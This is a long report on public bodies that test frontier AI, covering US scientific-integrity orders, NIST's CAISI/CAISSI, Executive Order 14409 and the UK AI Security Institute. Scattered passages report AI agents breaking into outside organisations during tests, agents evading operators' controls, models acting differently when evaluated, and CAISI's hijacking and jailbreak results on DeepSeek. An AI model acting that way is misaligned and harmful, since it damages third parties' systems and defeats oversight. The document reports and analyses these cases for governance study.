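# Institutions that join national security, AI safety and scientific integrity: existing models, precedents and design problems

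## Three sets of rules: national security, AI safety and scientific integrity

A hybrid institution is a public body, or a fixed arrangement between public bodies, that answers to security agencies, does safety research and claims scientific standing. Security agencies are intelligence, defence and weapons bodies that work under secrecy rules, such as the US National Security Agency or Britain's GCHQ. Two prominent examples of hybrid institutions in artificial intelligence are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Both test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, sometimes before their release. Older hybrid institutions exist in cryptography, nuclear weapons, arms inspection and biosecurity, the oldest dating from the 1940s.

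Staff at an institution that joins national security, AI safety and scientific integrity work under three sets of rules that developed separately and for different purposes. Much of the time the rules are compatible, but conflicts arise when someone discovers something.

### One finding, three claims on it

Suppose a government tester finds that a new AI model can break into software that many hospitals run.

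A security agency's first instinct is to keep the flaw secret. Hostile states could exploit it, and the agency may want to exploit it too, since foreign networks probably run the same software. An official therefore classifies the finding, which legally restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Superiors then decide what to do, along a chain of command that ends with a minister or a president. The tester can object to those superiors but to hardly anyone else.

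A safety researcher wants to remove the hazard. That means telling the company and the hospitals, and perhaps delaying the model's release until somebody has patched the software. Publishing the finding in a journal is secondary, and privately telling the few people who can fix the problem may be enough. The researcher would not accept the finding being withheld from them while the model goes on sale.

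Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four meanings of "safety": research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability engineering for systems already in use, and the design of governance institutions. Hybrid bodies in AI mostly test for dangerous capabilities, which is also the part of safety that security agencies care about most. An official and an alignment researcher who both promise "safety" may mean different things without realizing it.

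Finally, a scientist wants the method made public so that others can repeat the test and find any mistakes. The scientist also wants the freedom to report results that embarrass the company or the ministry, as well as unremarkable ones, such as a model's failed attempt to break into a system.

These descriptions exaggerate the differences somewhat. Security agencies also defend networks and get flaws fixed, safety researchers keep back details that would help an attacker, and many scientists withhold their data until they publish. But the three fields do have different defaults, and people tend to follow the default when they have no time to argue.

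### Merton's norms and Guston's boundary organizations

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the norms of science in 1942, when Nazi Germany was judging physics by the race of the physicist. He described four norms. Universalism means that people judge a claim by impersonal tests, whoever made it. What Merton called communism means that findings belong to everyone, and he regarded secrecy as its direct opposite. Disinterestedness requires scientists to answer to expert peers who would catch cheating, but it doesn't require them to be unusually virtuous. Organized skepticism means that scientists withhold judgment until the evidence is in, even on subjects that a church or state doesn't want them to examine.

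Real scientists fall short of these norms. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed researchers working on the Apollo moon rocks and published his results in 1974, found them fiercely partisan about their own theories and at times secretive, and some thought this made science work better. The norms are still a useful checklist for secret research, because secrecy damages some of them more than others. Classification ends common ownership outright. Universalism and skepticism can survive in weakened form if scientists from outside the agency are cleared to examine its secret evidence thoroughly. Disinterestedness is harder to protect, since a reviewer who depends on the agency for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

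In 2001 the political scientist David Guston described "boundary organizations", which work on the border between science and politics. They produce things that both sides can use for their own purposes, such as patents or technical assessments. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them, and the organization is separately accountable to each side. Guston argued that this double accountability keeps the organization stable, because it succeeds by satisfying both sides, and that isolating it from either would not help.

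His examples came from civilian life, such as the technology transfer office at the US National Institutes of Health, and scientists could generally read what those bodies produced. They often can't do so with a hybrid institution. Security agencies fund it and give it orders directly, while its contact with science may depend on papers that must pass prepublication review, an official check before a scientific text can be published. Much of the design problem is finding a substitute for the scrutiny of scientists who can read the institution's work.

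### How the US government has defined scientific integrity

In the United States, scientific integrity is also governed by written policy, which has changed with the presidency. In *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023), the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science across agencies, gave the federal government its first common definition: "the adherence to professional practices, ethical behavior, and the principles of honesty and objectivity" in doing, managing, using and communicating science. The Council named inclusivity, transparency and protection from inappropriate influence as hallmarks. Its model policy for agencies forbade anyone to suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes, and put a senior career employee, one who stays when the president changes, in charge of complaints.

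President Trump replaced this on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It required agencies to return to the integrity policies of 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, until they had written new ones. The order defines gold standard science as reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative across disciplines, sceptical of its own assumptions, built around falsifiable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results as worthwhile, and free of conflicts of interest. Most of these nine properties resemble the scientific norms that Merton described.

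The dispute has mainly been about who should enforce the rules. Under the order, a "senior appointee", meaning a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the senior civil service, runs the process for handling alleged violations. The appointee may consult scientists but does not have to, and can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline.

Nearly 4,900 people had signed an open letter against the order by the time Tollefson and Garisto (2025) reported on the dispute in *Nature*, in *Trump’s call for ‘gold standard science’ prompts outcry*. The signatories said appointees would have wide latitude to treat ordinary scientific work as misconduct. The order's text only partly supports this claim. It limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. But the appointee's remit covers any violation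 of the order, including breaches of loosely defined duties such as documenting how uncertainty spreads through a model. One senior official told Tollefson and Garisto that such duties could become "a cudgel to punish almost anyone". The Office of Rep. Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* contains much the same objection to letting appointees investigate, discipline and "correct" science on their own authority.

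The Center for Open Science's *COS Statement on “Restoring Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* (2025) carries some extra weight because the Center exists to promote several of the practices on Trump's list. The Center objects that hardly any single study meets all nine standards, while the order sets no standard for non-scientific information. An official could therefore reject good evidence for being imperfect and decide based on ideology instead.

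Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, answered the critics in *Science*. According to *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025), he argued that appointees should help direct taxpayer-funded research because they represent the people, and he warned of "the excessive influence of the scientific establishment". He did not directly address the enforcement powers. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought it was reasonable to fear that the order could be misused, but he also blamed scientists for years of slow and defensive responses to error.

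Kratsios has a point that elected governments should decide what public laboratories work on. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) already let political appointees set research priorities, but it barred anyone from using those priorities to suppress findings, and his argument has no bearing on that ban.

So far the evidence on how the order works is mixed. Daniel (2025), in *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*, found that agencies mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), who work for an advocacy group, collected harsher cases in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*. In June 2025, for example, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of the Commerce Department, as NIST is, discontinued its climate science website and sent visitors elsewhere,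 with a banner that cited compliance with the order. None of their cases involves an appointee disciplining a scientist, so the use of the order for that purpose remains a fear.

For hybrid institutions, a clause near the end of the order matters more than any of this. Where an agency's actions pertain to foreign or military affairs, or to a national or homeland security function, the order applies only so far as the head of the agency decides, "in his or her sole and exclusive discretion". By contrast, the National Science and Technology Council's earlier model policy lets classification limit what scientists may publish but not the ban on political interference, so officials would still be barred from altering a classified finding for political reasons. That policy followed an older American practice, seen in President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189, of restricting basic research only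 through classification. The Biden White House likewise endorsed scientists' freedom to talk to the press in 2022, but only about unclassified research, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

An exemption at the agency head's discretion removes the obligation to follow the rules, but security bodies may still choose to follow them. The Department of Defense's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) commits the department to the order's principles and describes research that ranges from open university work to classified projects.

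### Why AI brings the three together

Testing AI for danger draws on knowledge that governments keep secret. Judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon requires people who know which answers are correct, and those people hold security clearances. Much the same is true of advanced hacking and some of the biology used in weapons. A university laboratory can write its own test questions, but when the questions are advanced enough to matter, it will have trouble telling a nearly correct answer from nonsense.

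Companies own the models, so a government tester needs either the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it, and the company has trade secrets to protect and a launch date to meet. Openness can also undermine the tests. If testers publish their questions, the questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model then passes or fails for the wrong reasons. Published results may also be less conclusive than in other fields, because, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

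In 2026 the tests themselves became security incidents. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A body that runs such tests needs to be as cautious as a security agency. The outsiders whose systems are at risk also have a strong claim to hear from its safety researchers and scientists what went wrong.

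### Four questions for every case

Comparing bodies as different as a code-making agency and a biosecurity board takes a fixed set of questions. Rost did something similar by putting six questions from political theory to six ways of governing AI, with the warning that one analyst's ratings of six cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes. That warning carries over to any comparison of this size. Four plainer questions pick out the places where security, safety and science collide:

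1. **Who sets the standard?** Somebody decides what counts as a sound test, a strong cipher or a tolerable risk.
2. **Who judges?** Somebody applies the standard to a particular model, weapon or paper, and may or may not depend on the people who wrote it.
3. **Who may publish?** This covers the method and the unwelcome result as well as the headline finding.
4. **Who can overrule or dismiss?** A finding is worth little if the person who dislikes it can rewrite it, or can sack whoever found it.

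The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, sets rules for science in general in *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order that took effect on 19 August 2026. The standard comes from Trump's order and the White House guidance that followed it. The department's own definition keeps honesty, objectivity and transparency but omits protection from inappropriate influence, which the 2023 definition included.

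The Secretary of Commerce picks a senior employee as Scientific Integrity Officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. The officer screens each complaint, chooses five department employees to investigate the serious ones, and makes the final determination. Complaints about people directly under the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary go to the department's Inspector General instead. Units with their own procedures may keep them and judge their own cases, as long as those procedures don't conflict with the president's order.

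NIST adopted fairly generous publication rules in 2024. Papers go through technical review, but reviewers may not censor, unreasonably delay or suppress results. Scientists need approval only for official statements that could be read as judgments on government policy. Classification still limits what they can publish or say. The Secretary chooses the officer who makes the final decision in the department's own process and, under the president's order, decides whether the gold standard rules apply to national-security work.

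## The United States: AI testing between a standards agency and the security agencies

The US government's main civilian tester of AI models is a small centre inside NIST, an agency that mostly works on measurement and voluntary technical standards. The centre has a budget of about $10 million a year and tests models on subjects including hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, about which security agencies know far more than they publish. At first, civilian scientists led this work and the security agencies helped. In June 2026, President Trump gave the director of the NSA the main responsibility for judging AI models' hacking skills, and administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

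### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden ordered work on safe and trustworthy AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the institute had more than 200 partners among universities, companies and foreign allies, and aimed to develop scientific benchmarks for risk. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some leading developers did not join the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

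Security agencies took part early. In November 2024 the institute began chairing a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Such tests needed both the agencies' classified knowledge and the institute's agreements with companies, which gave access to their models for testing.

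Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that his predecessors had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks he gave it. CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and develop test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Lutnick also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American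 technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The last task is hard to reconcile with the others. People who compare American models with Chinese ones should be indifferent to the result, but the same small staff was told to help one side win.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as more or less the same as before. Serena Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, saw a larger shift. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) wrote that the old institute had promised to advance the science of AI safety together with universities and civil society, while the new one put industry first. She added that the narrowing had started under Biden, when NIST turned a proposed working group on society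 and technology for the institute's outside partners into one on safety and security.

In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its partners' consortium and, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), added the promotion of American AI to the consortium's work. In September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became CAISSI, and its task list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the 2025 list with the new term put in. On paper the centre therefore had the same job in late 2026 as in 2025, including the unclassified evaluations, but a large change came from an order that barely mentions NIST.

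### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending computer networks. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, willing companies and CISA, the civilian agency that protects American networks. The clearinghouse would find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the patches. Hospitals could then learn of a flaw in their software without anyone publishing it, which is roughly what a safety researcher would want.

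Section 3 concerns the AI models themselves. It gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no definition beyond this.
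3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government promises confidentiality and protection of the company's intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

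The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out a licensing or permit requirement. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company cannot use it to challenge its designation.

NIST has a modest role in the procedure. The three lead agencies must consult its director, among other officials, about the procedure as a whole. But when the NSA director makes the determination, the order lists the people to consult as the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and representatives of the Pentagon, and does not include NIST. On the TRAINS taskforce, by contrast, civilian evaluators had chaired the meetings.

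The procedure covers only hacking. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would never become a covered frontier model. Biological and chemical risks are left to CAISSI's unclassified evaluations and whatever the agencies do among themselves. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, in the sense of making systems follow human values, towards AI security. It also warns that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order provides no new funding.

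By 4 August a White House official had said that the framework was complete and on time, and that talks about the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration did not publish the framework, and two months later outsiders still had no definition of a covered frontier model or criteria for choosing a trusted partner.

### One official sets the threshold and applies it

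The most developed criticism of this arrangement comes from Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that the NSA director sets the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake.

This kind of testing is easy to get wrong. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. In open science, another laboratory can rerun the test with better tools and get a higher score. If only the office that wrote the test sees the result, a mistakenly low score just looks reassuring. A test that overstates the model's abilities takes up the developer's time and attention, and the developer may never learn what the test supposedly found.

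The text of the order is less clear than Liu's criticism suggests. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could refer to the threshold alone. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies, without naming the official who answers. Still, lawyers read the passage as Liu does. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final determination belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST. The order names no one else to decide whether a model qualifies, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the agencies have since appointed someone.

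The system is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complaining that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The article agreed that developers cannot opt out of the assessment and may not even know about it. They can only refuse the next step, which is handing over access. Koopman's complaint is strongest for models already on sale, because the NSA can test those like any other customer. To test an unreleased model properly, the NSA needs the developer's help, so a developer can keep some control by not cooperating.

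Refusing may have consequences, though. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may take a voluntary request from the NSA more seriously than the order requires.

The NSA also has its own interest in getting early access to models. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a month with a new and unusually good hacking model is valuable to it whatever the test shows. Most cryptographers believe it has already used one civilian standard for its own ends, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST eventually withdrew. This doesn't mean that the NSA would rig a benchmark, and its staff would have good reason to want an accurate one, since they must defend government systems against the same models. But outsiders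 can't check the accuracy for themselves. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors between the developers and the agencies, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, though cleared officials would still make the final decision.

### The halt in published assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on AI models. The story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the halt would last while the agencies implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. White House officials had already made it take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft,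 Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

Part of this was a dispute over who would evaluate models. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted evaluations to give more weight to security, and the order did so. Other officials complained that it assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI had worked with the testers for years, so its support is some evidence that they were competent, but a company also has an interest in keeping a tester that it knows and that cannot compel it to do anything. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation.

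The halt was not total, since on 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. But in August members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, and in November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, still described publication as stopped. In late November NIST's page for the centre, by then showing its new name, still listed the July assessment under news.

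CAISSI still issued other kinds of document. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices for AI developers, written with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They cover incidents during training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, as happened several times that summer. A task group of NIST's consortium commented on the draft. The last step for developers is to report the incident, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the recipient only as "government". The choice of recipient matters because a civilian centre could collect the reports and publish what companies are getting wrong, as air accident investigators do, whereas an intelligence agency would probably classify them.

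NIST also continued to publish on methods. Its 2026 publications include a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models and another on monitoring AI systems after their release. The centre and NIST could therefore still explain in public how to test a model or handle an accident. But they had mostly stopped publishing findings about particular models, which are the part that customers, journalists and rival laboratories can check.

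### How much secrecy the tests need

Some secrecy is justified, and NIST itself practises it. In July 2026 it launched a platform that grades AI models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The data is secret to keep the questions out of future models' training data, not to guard against espionage.

Security officials can add their own reasons for secrecy. A good hacking test may use real flaws in real software, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals. Hostile states could learn which model to steal from a report that a model can break into a particular type of system. If the threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid attention could train its model to score just below it. Companies will also share an unreleased model more readily with people who are bound to secrecy. And the Congressional Research Service sees a benefit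 in early review, which gives agencies time to find ways of abusing a model before it is widely available.

These reasons justify hiding different things for different lengths of time. Test questions need to stay secret while the test is in use. A dangerous result needs to stay secret until somebody has patched the software, after which publishing it does little harm and helps others check the work. The threshold is harder because companies could exploit a precise one, but the government could describe in general terms what a covered model can do without giving the exact score. None of the reasons supports secrecy about who may become a trusted partner. Critiques such as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* object above all to the classified yardstick, and they are right that the order draws none of these distinctions. It classifies the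 whole benchmarking process and lets the agencies decide what to share.

Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that if the government collects details of unreleased models and their weaknesses in a few federal systems, those systems become attractive to foreign spies.

### DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and the charge of politics

CAISI's published work on Chinese models gives some idea of what the public lost. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. One of them cost about a third less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

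The largest differences concerned security. When CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents had to work with, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as the American agents. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a phrasing meant to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

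Critics could reasonably call the report political. Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI, and the centre that produced it had a mandate to promote American technology. The choice of questions also favoured American models. A test for Chinese government narratives will detect them mostly in Chinese models, and it cannot show whether American models have biases of their own.

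Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat many of the tests, which is the best reply to the criticism of bias. A biased choice of questions doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, and a sceptical laboratory could try the same jailbreak and publish a different number. The security results therefore deserve more confidence than the Secretary's conclusions from them. They also deserve more confidence than the narrative test, because deciding what counts as misleading takes political judgement.

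The assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 is further evidence that the centre could report results unwelcome to its own government. CAISI concluded that the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in the world when it came out on 16 June. Its general abilities were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Its safeguards had mixed results, but the summary that NIST (2026) published with the report describes it as potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The summary adds that users who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. The full report includes confidence intervals and appendices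 on method.

An office that existed to flatter American companies would be unlikely to have written this. An alarming account of Chinese progress does suit people who want a faster AI race. But if weak and strong results for China both count as propaganda, no result could clear the centre of that charge, so readers have to judge it by its method.

The more serious worry after June 2026 is about which assessments the centre publishes. The only one known to have come out during the halt concerned a Chinese model. There is an innocent explanation, since anyone can already download an open-weight model and no American company had shared secrets to make the test possible. Even so, if the centre publishes its findings on Chinese models but not those on American ones, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every figure is correct, and checking individual reports won't reveal it. A rule requiring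 the centre to publish every assessment after a fixed delay, or at least a list of the models it has tested, would solve much of the problem.

### Two departures and an informal line to the White House

In April 2026 the White House asked the head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the report carried by the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

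Neither departure is known to have followed a dispute about a test result, but the first shows that the White House can remove a director within days. That leaves a director poorly placed to insist on publishing something the White House dislikes, and the next candidate will know this. Raman also has the rest of NIST to run, so nobody has run the centre full time for months.

The Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story contains no example of an altered finding, and the White House did not answer the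 AP's specific questions about the centre.

The centre could benefit from being closer to the president. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and some people told the Associated Press that closeness could bring it prominence and perhaps money. It relies on the expertise of the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, which take orders from the president but not from the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who considers dangerous AI models a national emergency will not want warnings to go up through a standards agency. Distance from the White House also didn't protect the centre in June, when officials there stopped its reports despite having no formal control over it.

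Much of this is a persuasive argument for a formal line of reporting, because an informal one leaves little record. Commerce's new scientific integrity procedure has weaknesses, and it depends on someone being able to complain that a named official changed or delayed a finding. If an official drops a result after a phone call from the White House, there may be no record for an investigator to find. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. That hope is compatible with a direct line to the president, provided that the experts can also publish and the White House puts its instructions in writing.

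### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". On September 29, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

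An external auditor under the accord would do some of the same work as CAISSI. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One answer is that companies can limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm, as the agency noted. The government's agreements with developers are also voluntary, but a company that withdrew would at least have to explain itself to the government. For cars, by contrast, federal officials run the crash tests themselves, publish the data and set national standards.

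On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. ExecutiveGov also lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, as members. None of them comes from the Commerce Department or NIST. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that giving such roles to Clayton and Michael presents AI safety as a security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

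Ferguson's membership is a partial answer, since the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law. Trump also promised that the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force can learn what people are worried about through this consultation, but not whether a classified test was any good. Judging that would take scientists with clearances and permission to disagree.

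The Force appears to have published no findings of its own by late November. The White House announced that Trump had formally established it and had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers. The Justice Department also created a task force, partly as its point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the department's task force as coordinating investigations, recommending enforcement priorities and developing guidance for prosecutors.

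## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests frontier models, studies how to control them and advises ministers on the risks. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has much more money than its American counterpart. It was still issuing public warnings in late 2026, months after White House officials had told the American body to stop publishing its assessments. But AISI has no legal power over AI companies, and that autumn the White House interrupted its access to new models by asking the companies to withhold them.

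### A research body inside a ministry

AISI has no founding statute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that ministers once planned a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety. AISI therefore remains part of a ministry, and ministers can rename it or change its remit without asking Parliament.

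AISI's place in government has become a little unclear. In late November 2026 its website still put it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had written to MPs from the Cabinet Office in September, and the House of Commons committee investigating AI safety oversaw a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In a dispute, it could be hard to tell which minister can give the institute orders.

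The best available figure for AISI's budget is an indirect one from WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, which puts it at about eight times the American centre's, or roughly $80 million a year. AISI may also get some of another £500 million that the government's 2026 Budget set aside for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't specify its share.

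AISI has about 200 staff, roughly 100 of them technical experts, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026). This source is an automated summary of a single interview, so the numbers are approximate. Besides testing models, the staff work out how people might misuse them, fund outside researchers and take part in diplomacy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing good technical people into government despite paying less than private companies.

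The institute was put inside government to give it access to secrets. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the evaluators need "very sensitive knowledge". AISI gets some of that knowledge from partners such as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Its natural partner on hacking is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of GCHQ that protects British networks.

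The three sides appeared together in April 2026, after AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the government wrote publicly to business leaders about the danger, and that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, published a letter in the *Financial Times* urging organisations to improve their security. A civilian body had measured the capability, a security agency told people how to respond, and the public heard about both. Two months later, Trump's order made the same kind of measurement a classified process in the United States.

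Horne and AISI both wanted companies to take the threat seriously, so the April warning, though handled well, doesn't show who would win if AISI and GCHQ disagreed about publishing. One case also can't show what the two tell each other in private.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI is most open about its tools. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so anyone can examine how the software presents a task to a model and scores the answer. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted Inspect, including some in the United States.

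The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also fairly open about general results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well models do on several kinds of task. In chemistry and biology, for example, it compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. Its autonomy tasks include simplified versions of AI research and of a model copying itself from one computer to another. The published results cover subsets of a larger collection of tasks. AISI describes these subsets as representative, but readers can't check this because they can't see the other tasks.

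The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its research page that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its "methods and research objectives". Keeping methods secret is easy to defend where they involve weapons or unpatched software, but secret objectives are more of a problem for science because outsiders can't tell whether AISI found nothing in some area or never looked.

Some findings are mainly useful to the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. A description of a working jailbreak would help attackers until the company fixed it, and a safety researcher would tell the company first anyway. The difficulty arises if the company decides that the flaw is tolerable and releases the model. AISI can't order a fix, and if it publishes over the company's objections, it risks not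 being invited to test the next model.

### From "safety" to "security"

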